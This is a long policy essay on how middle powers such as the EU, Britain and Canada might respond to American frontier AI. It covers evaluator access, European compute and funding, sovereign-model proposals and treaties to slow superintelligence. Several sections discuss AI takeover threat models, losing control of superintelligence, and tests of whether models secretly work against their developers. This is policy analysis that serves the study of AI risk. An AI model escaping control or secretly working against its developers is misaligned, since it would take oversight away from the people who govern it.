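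A place in alignment research does least to address a middle power's other concern, which is whose interests the system serves. Apollo's pilot tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions. A model could pass all of these tests and still serve an American policy that harms Europe, because it would be doing what its developer wanted. Evaluators with full access to training might discover a hidden instruction to favour one government, but they couldn't object to an open one. Only a say over the model's written principles would address this concern directly, and developers aren't obliged to give foreign governments one. The nearest substitute is for allies to publicly propose specific wording, such as a rule that the model must not help anyone overthrow an elected government, and ask each company whether it will adopt it.

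### Legitimacy and talent

SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff and too many friends at the company, and Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. To SE Gyges, presenting METR as a meaningful check looks like an attempt to evade oversight.

Government testers could unintentionally weaken oversight. Once a developer can say that Britain's institute tested its model, British ministers will find it awkward to call the model unsafe, and voters may assume that the government approved it, even though the institute had no power to refuse approval. A government can reduce this risk by insisting on Apollo's condition, the right to say publicly what it could not examine, and by leaving if a company restricts it too much. The threat to leave has some force because the company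 would lose both the endorsement and the free testing. The threat is strongest from a government that also has legal powers, which puts the EU in a better position than Britain.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, have called for evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Governments may not meet that standard. Britain buys American AI, seeks investment in data centres and wants continued access, so its ministers have reasons not to upset a developer. An institute whose director can publish without asking a minister would be more credible than one that reports through the department responsible for attracting investment.

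A country with a seat in alignment research may also lose its best people to the companies. A young researcher who spends two years inside Anthropic on a civil-service salary will know what the company needs and what it pays. If she takes a job there, her government will have trained an employee for the company it was supposed to monitor. But people move in the other direction too. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist, and someone who had never worked in a frontier laboratory could not easily have replaced him.

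Higher pay would help most, and it is cheap by the standards of AI policy. Doubling a salary of £100,000 for 200 researchers costs £20 million a year. A government could also send people for a fixed term and require them to wait a year before joining a company they have evaluated. It would need to give them serious work and enough computing power when they come home, or the waiting period would mostly delay their departure.

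## What would an independent frontier capability take?

Researchers who return from American laboratories will want a project that justifies the move, and the most ambitious would be an independent frontier capability. Europe already has Mistral and its Large 4 model, and the EU is trying to get much larger data centres built. Europe still has much further to go on some inputs than on others.

| Input | At the frontier | Europe or a coalition | Gap |
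|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Campuses of a gigawatt or more | Up to seven planned sites, the large ones above 120 megawatts | Very large |
| Chips | American designs, mostly made in Taiwan | The same chips, if Washington permits | No real substitute |
| Electricity | Needs of the largest training runs double yearly | 25 gigawatts reserved in France alone | Small on paper |
| Money | Over $700 billion from five US companies in 2026 | About €30 billion hoped for over several years | At least twentyfold |
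| Researchers | Teams with years of frontier experience | Many good scientists, few such teams | Moderate |
| Security | Closed models under guard | Shared sites in many countries | Hard to measure |
| Time | Models already in service | Most new public capacity from mid-2028 | Eighteen months, if nothing slips |

### Compute and chips

Mistral's cluster near Paris is small by frontier standards. Aicentral's *Sovereign Compute* reports that the company borrowed $830 million against 13,800 Nvidia chips in February 2026. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a recent chip, the cluster would take twelve weeks to reach California's frontier threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A run of 10²⁷ operations would take 2.3 years, and the model would be out of date before it was finished.

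Mistral wants to expand its computing capacity to a gigawatt. ASML and four other large European buyers have reportedly ordered several years' worth of this future capacity (Stanciuc, *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, 2026). At a summit in Paris on 2 December, Mistral and ASML also agreed to develop European compute for advanced models (Boursorama, *Huit géants industriels européens s'engagent sur des projets*, 2026). Macron said that the summit's projects had no fixed budgets or timetables yet (UNN, *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China*, 2026).

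The EU's main public effort is the AI gigafactory, a large data centre for training and running models. In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven, offering up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoping for at least €20 billion from private investors. The EU's supercomputing body and 18 member states will jointly buy computing time from the winners, so the public money works as a guaranteed order (The Brussels Times, *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*). For the first phase, the EU offers €100 million to each of four medium-sized projects and €200 million to each of three large ones, or €1 billion in total. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) gives the same figure for the money committed so far.

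The large sites could be useful for serious training. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that they must eventually hold at least four times as many advanced chips as Europe's strongest existing AI factory, and the original plan was for about 100,000 chips each. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations in about four months if it did nothing else, but the Commission also wants gigafactories to serve start-ups, universities and public authorities. Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* (2026) puts a gigafactory's power demand at more than 120 megawatts. Seven sites of 120 megawatts would together draw 840 megawatts, less than OpenAI's Stargate project in Abu Dhabi at full size.

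The gigafactories will use American chips. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to supply them. Noetra, Japan's new national project for AI in robots and factories, also plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Brookings recommends stockpiling chips and supporting manufacturers such as Japan's Rapidus and South Korea's Samsung, but concedes that this wouldn't close the gap. At the Paris summit, Airbus, ASML, BMW and Siemens promised new centres for chip design, but even a good European design for a leading-edge chip would currently have to be made by TSMC or Samsung.

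### Electricity, money, people and time

Electricity looks like the easiest input. Macron says France has reserved 25 gigawatts of grid power for data-centre projects, although only 0.9 gigawatts was installed at the end of 2025 (Enikos' *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς* (2026)). Other countries have less spare power, and Key4biz names the Italian grid as one of the main difficulties for Italy's bid. Chatham House also notes that the power needed to train frontier models doubles every year, so a site built for today's largest training run would have only an eighth of the power needed for the largest run three years later.

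Money is much scarcer. Brookings expects Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and the whole gigafactory programme would equal about 5 per cent of that. Nieuws.nl's *Deutsche Telekom investeert 100 miljoen in AI-bedrijf Mistral* reports that Mistral raised €3 billion in September at a valuation of €21 billion, about one-sixtieth of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public.

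The EU's headline investment figures need careful reading. Of the €200 billion it announced in February 2025, the Commission assembled €50 billion largely from existing programmes, according to Warso (2026) in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race*. Private investors pledged the other €150 billion over five years on the condition that Europe improve its rules. Some of that money may have been coming anyway. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen now estimates that "tech sovereignty" needs at least €500 billion and promises a financing proposal, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. A planned €50 billion equity fund depends on private money that the EU doesn't control, as Gupta (2026) points out in *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum*.

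Researchers cost much less than chips. Employing a thousand of them at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, whereas a one-gigawatt site costs tens of billions. Keeping them is harder than paying them, because the best ones want to run large experiments and will move to wherever they can get the computing power. South Korea has done well with modest means. By its science ministry's count, cited by Brookings, it produced eight notable models in 2025, compared with 59 from the US and 35 from China. None of the eight matches the best American or Chinese models.

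A closed frontier model also needs protection from theft and sabotage, and the European habit of spreading sites across countries makes this harder. One consortium bidding for a gigafactory would spread it over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden (TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* (2026)). That design would survive the loss of one site, but spies could target it in any of the four countries. Publishing the weights removes the problem of theft but also gives up any advantage over rivals.

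Time may be the scarcest input. At the end of November 2026, an EU envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Brookings expects the first gigafactories to open around mid-2028, just after that window closes. The Commission has already moved the deadline for bids on the large sites from 12 November to 3 December, then to 30 December (El Derecho, *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*). Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called the first of these delays "very regrettable", but said member states had asked for the extra time to arrange financing and contracts (ECO, *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA*, 2026).

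### Leicht's moonshot

Anton Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* (2026) within days of the June order that cut off Fable 5. He still prefers partnership with the US, but argues that a reasonable country would want its own frontier system at almost any price if two premises hold. The first is that frontier AI gives its owners a decisive economic and military advantage. The second is that mutual dependence cannot restrain an erratic American administration. Leicht thinks nobody disputes that the conclusion follows from these premises. Sceptics, including Leicht, have disputed the premises themselves, but he finds that the evidence for both keeps growing.

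In an interview with Reed, Leicht estimated that the project would cost about $500 billion over four years. The EU, Canada and Australia together produce roughly $25 trillion a year, so it would take about half a per cent of their income each year. Leicht expects the cost to rise by about $100 billion for every six months of delay. The gigafactories took 22 months to go from announcement to the latest bid deadline, and a delay of that length would add nearly $370 billion.

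Leicht argues that no middle power could build a frontier capability alone. Middle powers' capital markets are too shallow to fund one privately, and being second-best is bad business. xAI, for example, now rents computing power to Anthropic. Governments would therefore have to pay, and no single government could afford it. Washington could also easily intimidate a lone country by threatening its trade and security as well as its access to chips.

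Leicht's likely members are the EU, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea would contribute a lot, but he doubts that they would reliably join, since they depend on American security guarantees. He would keep membership open to them and offer cooperation to countries such as Norway and Switzerland. An overambitious membership list would be dangerous, because losing a member halfway could wreck the project. For instance, the US might offer Britain large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and Leicht doubts that Britain would refuse.

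He therefore wants members to commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance, so they can't easily take it back. Suppose a member expects benefits worth 30 from the project and owes contributions of 20. Staying is worth 10, so an American offer of 15 would tempt it away. If it has already paid 12 and can't recover the money, it owes only 8 more, so staying is worth 22 and the US has to offer more than that. Prepayment works less well against threats. A government that feared losing American protection against Russia or China might leave even if that meant losing a very large deposit. Prepayment also binds the members' voters to a project that might be failing.

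Brookings expects American pressure even on a much smaller effort. Washington could attach conditions to chip licences, tighten the terms of cloud contracts, impose tariffs on semiconductors or use its security ties to discourage members. Brookings also describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, which says that countries in Pax Silica may not belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was apparently a response to a new Chinese-led AI organisation, but its wording is broad enough to cover a project among allies. Nobody outside the department knows whether it was sent.

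Leicht says readers can take the essay as a plan, since the sum is affordable, nation states plausibly have the energy and talent, and governments have funded larger things when they felt threatened. They can also take it as a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that shows a goal is hopeless by spelling out what it would require. On this reading, talk of sovereign frontier AI should stop because nobody will do what the essay describes.

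The second reading fits the events of 2026 better. Governments have found about €1 billion for the first phase of the gigafactories and can't get the bids in on time. The plan also has a problem that more willpower wouldn't solve. Middle powers need the project most if Washington is ready to coerce them, but that is also when Washington would be most likely to refuse them the chips. The essay is still valuable because it gives ministers a rough estimate of what "sovereign AI" in the literal sense would cost.

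Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, guywj suggests that before attempting the moonshot, the same coalition should pool its chokepoints and use them to demand access to American models. This would take as much political commitment as the moonshot but far less money, and the coalition could still attempt the moonshot if the demand failed. Washington could try to buy off the coalition's members under either plan.

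### Cheaper versions

ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea share the cost of research and access to their data centres. Outsiders could use a gigafactory, for example, if they contributed to it and gave access to their own machines. The club would look for new technical approaches, because ECFR thinks the current one may be reaching its limits. ECFR acknowledges that a cheaper approach would probably still work better with more compute. This is a serious concession, because an American company could copy a European breakthrough and run it on far more chips.

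Under the Brookings proposal, called "modular sovereignty", member countries would pool large training runs, data centres and testing, but keep control of their own applications. They would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and defence, where buyers care who operates a system and under whose law. China is strong in cheap robots, so competing on price would fail. Governments would commit part of their purchasing to the members' products, and only countries that kept contributing would keep their access. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had capital and binding orders, with Gaia-X, a European cloud initiative that spent years on standards and never produced a competitor to the American cloud providers.

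Others want a "CERN for AI", modelled on the laboratory near Geneva where European countries share particle accelerators that none would build alone. Von der Leyen has used the phrase for the gigafactories, but the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is closer to CERN. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced that Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland had launched it with the Commission on 2 December 2026. A public consortium will own a non-profit laboratory, which will hire researchers and distribute computing time among projects. It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

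The French presidency values EFAI's first phase at over €1 billion. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* reports that private partners, including AMD, have promised €800 million of this over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help rather than cash. The seven governments are considering a further 100 million chip-hours a year. That equals about 11,400 chips running day and night, which is fewer than Mistral has near Paris. The laboratory will divide this computing time among several teams.

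EFAI will work on models that predict how physical scenes change, on new ways of training, and on tools for science. If the present method of building AI stalls, this work could be well worth the money. Leicht is scathing about such programmes, which he expects to produce results only after American superintelligence is in use. His objection is strong when a government presents the research as a route to independence, but weaker when it presents it only as research.

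The cheapest option would be a near-frontier fallback, in which a country would store the best open-weight models, adapt them, and keep enough chips and engineers to run them if American services stopped. The EU is also paying for its own open model. In June the Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build one with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official languages (Pala, 2026, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*). Domyn has 5,760 recent Nvidia chips and will get up to 2.5 per cent of the EU's public supercomputing capacity for a year (Clubic, 2026, *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*). Despite its size, the model will probably trail the best Chinese open models in most tasks, except those in the smaller European languages, because it will be trained with so little compute.

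| Course | Would protect against | Would not protect against |
|---|---|---|
| Capability club | Paying several times for the same research and machines | A US ban on chip sales |
| Modular sovereignty | Foreign control of grids, hospitals and factories | Loss of the best general models |
| CERN-style centre | Loss of scientists and expertise | A cut-off in the next few years |
| Open-weight fallback | A sudden end to American services, or very high prices | Attackers with better models |
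| Other technical approaches | Being unprepared if current methods stall | Continued success of current methods |

The fallback is the only one of these that a country could have ready within months. It would protect least in areas where even a brief lead matters. In *EU’s AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*, Barczentewicz counts cybersecurity, military intelligence and financial markets among these areas.

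### Symphonie and Ariane

Europe has broken an American monopoly before. In 1967 France and West Germany agreed to build Symphonie, a pair of communications satellites. They planned to launch the satellites on Europa, a rocket with a British first stage, a French second and a German third. Europa never put a satellite into orbit, and the governments abandoned it in 1973.

That left American rockets. The US agreed to launch Symphonie only if the Europeans used it for experiments and not for commercial service, which would have competed with Intelsat. The two satellites reached orbit in December 1974 and August 1975 and worked well, but they couldn't earn money.

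France already wanted its own launcher, and the American conditions gave it a strong argument for one. In July 1973 European ministers agreed on a package that gave France the rocket that became Ariane, Britain a maritime communications satellite, and West Germany Spacelab, a laboratory that would fly in the American Space Shuttle. France paid more than 60 per cent of Ariane's cost and its space agency ran the project, which avoided the divided management of Europa. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979 and later won a large part of the world market, partly through luck. The US had moved most commercial satellites to the Shuttle, then stopped launching them on it after the Challenger disaster of 1986.

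Spacelab, the integration half of the same package, went less well. Europe built the laboratory and gave the first unit to NASA in return for a shared first mission. After that, Europeans had to pay to fly in it. But they gained experience with crewed spaceflight, which helped them join the International Space Station.

Ariane was feasible partly because France had already put a satellite into orbit with its own rocket in 1965, and European firms could make the engines. Most importantly, the goal didn't change. Communications satellites needed the same orbit in 1979 as in 1973, so a rocket that took over six years to develop was still worth having. By contrast, if the length of task that AI can handle doubled only once a year, it would grow about 85-fold in that time. Ariane also didn't have to beat American rockets. It had to reach orbit reliably at an acceptable price. Many uses of AI similarly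 need a reliable, affordable system rather than the best one, which is encouraging for a near-frontier fallback but much less so for a moonshot.

The cost is also far higher. If France paid 60 per cent of Leicht's $500 billion, it would owe $75 billion a year, more than it spends on defence. Washington could also stop a European AI project by refusing to supply Nvidia chips, whereas it controlled no component that could have stopped Ariane. It could not stop Britain's bomb that way either, but only because Britain could make its own plutonium.

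### Would a partial capability improve the terms?

A country that intends to integrate might still want some capability of its own, to bargain with. In the earlier example, an ally that could secure 15 without the US got 27.5 from a deal, and a Chinese offer worth 25 raised this to 32.5. A near-frontier system that raised the ally's fallback from 15 to 25 would also add 5 to what it got from the deal, even if it never had to rely on the system. If the US cut the ally off, the system would be worth the full 10. If the probability of a cut-off is p, improving the fallback by an amount D is therefore worth D(1 + p)/2 on average. At a 20 per cent risk, the system is worth 6, and the ally should be willing to pay up to that.

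The calculation includes only what would still be available during a dispute with the US, such as installed chips, trained engineers and stored weights, and not a plan to train a better model on next year's Nvidia chips. The gain would also shrink if the US treated the project as disloyal and offered worse terms, which is one reason to build the fallback quietly and describe it, truthfully, as insurance.

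The other objection is that the money would be better spent on adoption. Von der Leyen puts the share of EU businesses using AI in 2025 at 37 per cent, against 66 per cent in Finland. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* warns that countries that fail to deploy AI at scale may lose part of their sovereignty to those that succeed. Data centres and engineers serve both adoption and independence, since the machines that would run a fallback in a crisis can run ordinary work until then. Training a general model from scratch is much harder to justify, because a better one is usually free to download. The exceptions are models for languages and specialised fields that foreign developers neglect.

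Public purchasing could also pay for both. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods, works and services a year, according to Brookings, and half a per cent of that would equal all the public money planned for the gigafactories. Orders from hospitals and railways would give European suppliers income and experience, and the buyers would learn to use AI. A rule to buy European could force a hospital to accept a worse system, as in the story Europe 2031 tells about 2027. Governments could avoid this by requiring instead that a European operator be able to take over the service, whoever trained the model.

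The gigafactories also depend on demand. TelecomTV reports that Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is wary of the economics. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) cites the Commission's estimate that each site needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Public money covers about a third of that, and the operators have to earn the rest from customers. If too few European firms have learned to use AI by 2028, the operators will have trouble selling their computing capacity.

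## Should middle powers try to slow or prevent superintelligence instead?

A guaranteed share of American AI, or a fallback model on European chips, is useful only if superintelligence stays under human control. If it doesn't, every country loses, whether it integrated with the leading nation, bought its AI or stayed neutral. Some researchers conclude that middle powers should try to end the race to superintelligence instead of bargaining over their place in it.

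### The Vassal's Wager

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) makes the starkest case. It assumes that governments fail to agree on a way to prevent dangerous AI, and concentrates on scenarios in which AI takes over most of the work of AI research. From then on, one factor decides everything: how good each side's best AI is at improving AI. The leader improves fastest, so its lead can only grow until it can overpower everybody else. Superpowers that understand this will race, and the race can end in three ways:

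- One superpower wins and dominates the world permanently.
- A superpower that is losing attacks its rival's AI programme while it still can, which starts a major war.
- Developers lose control of the AI, and humanity dies out or permanently loses power.

Middle powers can't win a race to superintelligence or stop it alone. Suppliers of chip equipment could delay it, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within a few years. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten retaliation, but AI research has no clear threshold at which to retaliate, and a nuclear threat can't be carried out in small steps.

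That leaves what the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. For the wager to succeed, the superpower has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. It then has to respect the sovereignty of an ally that no longer has any recourse against it.

These are poor odds, but refusing the alliance hardly improves them, because the same catastrophe would kill people in neutral and allied countries alike. Joining is therefore a mistake only if it makes the race more dangerous, or if the country could do something else that makes the race safer.

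The model also depends heavily on its single factor. Trailing developers have recently been catching up, but that is weak evidence about what will happen once AI does most AI research. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* offers no detailed forecast for the case where progress stalls before then, though it warns that middle powers would still lose diplomatic leverage if foreign companies automated much of their economies. The ordinary bargains over access and compute make much more sense if progress does stall.

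### A race nobody should win

Max Tegmark argues against the strategy a middle power would be joining, Amodei's entente of democracies. In *The Hopium Wars*, he calls the race to AGI a "suicide race" rather than an arms race, because both sides lose if either builds AGI before anyone can control it. He says a coalition that scales up quickly virtually guarantees that China will too, and that both will then cut corners on safety.

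Tegmark proposes that each country set safety standards for AI out of self-interest, as it does for medicines and aircraft. Companies could freely sell "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific goals such as driving or drug discovery. Developers of AGI would first have to give numerical evidence that it was safe, as nuclear operators must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in a million per year. The US and China would then coerce other countries into doing the same. Middle powers would get many of the benefits they want from integration, but would have little say over the standards.

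The main disagreement, as one reader of the essay pointed out, is that supporters of the entente tend to fear permanent authoritarian rule more than a loss of control, while Tegmark fears a loss of control more. A European government that is more worried about authoritarian rule has a reason to help the democracies win. It is also hard to say which systems count as tool AI, now that companies sell agents that work unsupervised for hours.

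In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. It could do so only if its abilities grew extremely fast, since rivals would otherwise keep up. But developers are most likely to lose control during such fast growth, and a system that can defeat a superpower's army is also a danger to its owner. They conclude that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers mutual restraint and races only because it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each would gain by racing whatever the other did.

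### When self-interest favours a pause

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game in which two states each decide once whether to race or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is the winner's advantage. Both get −C if the winner loses control. A winner that raced has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, and a winner that paused has none.

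Racing against a rival that has paused improves a state's chance of winning. A joint pause is stable if neither side gains by breaking it, which requires that for each side

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))p/r − 1

where p is the rival's chance of winning if both pause, r is the 15 per cent risk, and B is the boost from racing. B equals r/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about the technology. A state will pause even while its rival races if

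C ≥ (1 − r)W(e^B − 1)p/r − 1

For example, if two equal rivals (W = 1, σ = 0.1) both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races alone wins 82 per cent of the time, but each win is worth only 0.85 − 0.15C on average. Racing stops being worthwhile once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C > 1.6).

| Assumptions, for two equal rivals | A joint pause can hold if C is above | Each side pauses even if the other races if C is above |
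|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| More uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| The loser keeps some benefits (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| As in the first row, but with a 3% risk for the same boost | 12 | 55 |

Below the first threshold, both sides race. Between the two thresholds, either a joint race or a joint pause can last, and which one happens depends on whether the sides trust each other. Above the second threshold, neither side needs to trust the other in order to pause.

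Anyone who takes human extinction seriously will put C far above 1.6, so the result depends mostly on whether leaders accept the 15 per cent estimate. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys of researchers, but it covers catastrophes in general, and median forecasts of extinction are often nearer 5 per cent. As the last row shows, a leader who thinks the risk is 3 per cent and the gain in speed just as large needs a much stronger aversion to catastrophe to reach the same result.

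In a lopsided race, where the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both pause, the leader pauses regardless of its rival once C exceeds about 1.4, but the follower joins only when C exceeds 3.6. An ally that helps the US pull further ahead may therefore make the US more willing to pause and China less willing. Promising China a share of the benefits would lower W and make a joint pause easier for both.

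The model's assumptions favor a moratorium: pausing has no downside and removes all risk, and somebody still builds superintelligence safely afterwards. The model also has only two players, and Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more would leave less room for a pause. An independent European frontier project could be one of those additional players.

They argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, citing the AI safety institutes and President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so this trend is less steady than they suggest. Public opinion is better evidence. In a 2025 poll, 64 per cent of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it was safe and controllable.

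### Starting without the superpowers

The Vassal's Wager comes from a group that has also proposed an alternative, a treaty that middle powers could start themselves. Countries would sign early, but their obligations would begin only once the signatories had at least 20 per cent of both world output and world population. No country would have to provoke Washington or Beijing while the coalition was still small.

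Once the agreement was active, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. Penalties would increase as an outsider's research became more dangerous, from stricter export controls through targeted sanctions and embargoes to complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together so that the target couldn't single one out for retaliation. In extreme cases, members could treat dangerous AI research as an armed attack and claim a right to self-defence.

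Trade with a larger bloc is worth more, so each new member would make staying out more expensive. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, and the other, as the last holdout, would then have to join too.

Rich middle powers could not activate the treaty alone. The EU, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Canada and Australia produce more than a quarter of the world's output but have only about 9 per cent of its people. They would need India, or a group as large as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil combined. India has joined Pax Silica and signed its November declaration, so to join the treaty it would have to turn against a partnership it has just strengthened.

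The pressure might also be too weak. In Roussel and colleagues' model, if two equal rivals put C at 1, a penalty worth 7 per cent of a safe win is enough to keep a state from breaking a joint pause, but it takes a penalty worth 22 per cent to make a state stop while its rival is racing. Sanctions could plausibly reach the first figure, but they would be unlikely to reach the second if winning means dominating the world. The coalition would therefore be better at preserving a pause than at imposing one.

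A critic raised both this problem and the danger that the US would pressure members one at a time. Alex Amadori, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that sanctions could at least slow the superpowers while middle powers prepared military deterrence, which he thinks has a good chance of working. That is optimistic. The group's earlier paper called nuclear deterrence of AI development very shaky, and a conventional attack on a superpower's data centres could start the war the treaty is meant to prevent.

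Amadori suggests heavy penalties for members who defect, but he relies mainly on their conviction. Washington would struggle to tempt a government that believed even the best outcome of the race would be the end of its state. His answer makes sense for governments that believe this, but few of today's middle powers appear to.

### Starting with the superpowers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. The draft treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in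 a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI. The halt might last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving alignment problems.

The treaty's limit is so low that Mistral's cluster near Paris would reach it in about 20 hours, at the speed assumed earlier for a recent chip. Europe would therefore have to give up on building frontier AI, as would everyone else. But the treaty would also stop the gap between middle powers and the leading nations from widening. A middle power could keep its bargaining assets and catch up in using the AI that already exists, so it has a reason to favour a halt even if it doubts that AI will kill anyone.

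The draft gives middle powers few rights. Only the Executive Council could amend the treaty, and its first members would be the US and China. Other countries could only make recommendations. A country that withdrew would have to give up or permanently disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. Even then, members could sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was building superintelligence.

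However, Scher and colleagues allow for adding states with "specific leverage over AI development" to the Council. MIRI argues elsewhere that a halt can work without every country joining if the coalition controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. The US and China can't control all of these without the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. These four should ask for Council seats before they sign. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the treaty to a defensive alliance between former rivals, and allies normally expect a say in when they go to war.

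Small-scale cheating would be easy. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. A thousand hidden chips could exceed the treaty's limit in twelve days, but they would take over three years to reach 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand chips could reach that total in under four months, but they would draw at least seven megawatts. Satellites can usually detect a site of that size from its buildings, power supply and waste heat, so inspectors would have a fair chance of catching the most dangerous projects.

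This advantage would shrink over time. The computation needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold a year, so within about four years a permitted run could match one that needs 10²⁶ operations today. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, and would check compliance through interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers. Research is much harder to monitor than chips, because a researcher can work on an idea without a computer. The ban would also be an extraordinary restriction on science, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

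### What a halt would cost

If aligned superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, each year of delay would mean 30 million preventable deaths. A 10 per cent chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive amounts to 820 million expected deaths, so removing that risk would justify a delay of up to 27 years. Reducing the risk only to 5 per cent would justify up to about 14 years. The calculation leaves out future generations, and counting them would favour a longer delay. It also leaves out the poverty that AI might relieve sooner, which would favour a shorter one. On these figures, a short pause looks easy to defend, but justifying a halt of several decades requires either a higher estimate of the risk or giving a great deal of weight to people not yet born.

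A middle power that campaigned for a halt could lose its access to American AI and still fail to stop anyone. Suppose the race carries a 15 per cent risk of destroying everything the country values. If losing access would make a safe future a tenth less valuable to it, the campaign would have to reduce the risk to below 6 per cent to be worthwhile. If the loss were only a hundredth, reducing the risk to 14 per cent would be enough. A country acting alone is unlikely to achieve even that one-point reduction, so it should avoid measures that provoke Washington until many others are ready to act. This is why the coalition's activation threshold is one of its better ideas.

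### The 2026 calls to slow down

Support for slower development now also comes from within the AI industry. In July, a report described in Axios' *First look* (2026) called for the US and China to agree to a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called on companies to coordinate the pace of progress and on governments to cooperate globally. A leading developer was now asking for some of what Tegmark had demanded of it, although slowing development is a much smaller step than stopping it.

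Later that month, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, with another exchange planned by November, according to Reuters. Washington calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This resembles the early stages of the path to a treaty that Scher and colleagues outline. Under their plan, the two governments would next confidentially disclose their most dangerous systems to each other and give notice of large training runs. Limits on training would come later.

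Middle powers take no part in a bilateral dialogue, but they could make an agreement easier to verify. Records from ASML and TSMC would help inspectors trace advanced chips. Scher and colleagues also suggest putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could seize it if a superpower left the treaty.

The ban on nuclear tests is a partly encouraging precedent. In 1976 Sweden started an international group of scientists who spent two decades working out how to detect underground explosions with seismic stations. Their work became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 test-ban treaty. That system now detects tests very well, but the US and China never ratified the treaty, so it has not entered into force. Middle powers can show that an agreement could be verified, but they can't make the leading powers want one.

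### Caution from the inside

An integrated ally would have better information than an outsider, especially if its own evaluators worked inside the companies. It could also raise its concerns in private, where a president can change course without appearing to give in. In November 1950, Truman told reporters that the US was considering using the atomic bomb in Korea. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days. Britain had troops in Korea and was about as close an ally as the US had. Truman privately assured Attlee that he would consult him before using the bomb, but the published statement said only that he wished to keep Attlee informed, and Britain did not get a veto.

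MacAskill's plan for a joint project could give an ally more than that, since any four founders could block the release of a model. Without such a project, the next best option would be a clause in a supply or data-centre agreement that let an ally suspend its contribution without penalty if independent evaluators found that a developer was losing control of its systems. The clause would have the most force in agreements with countries that supply chip equipment.

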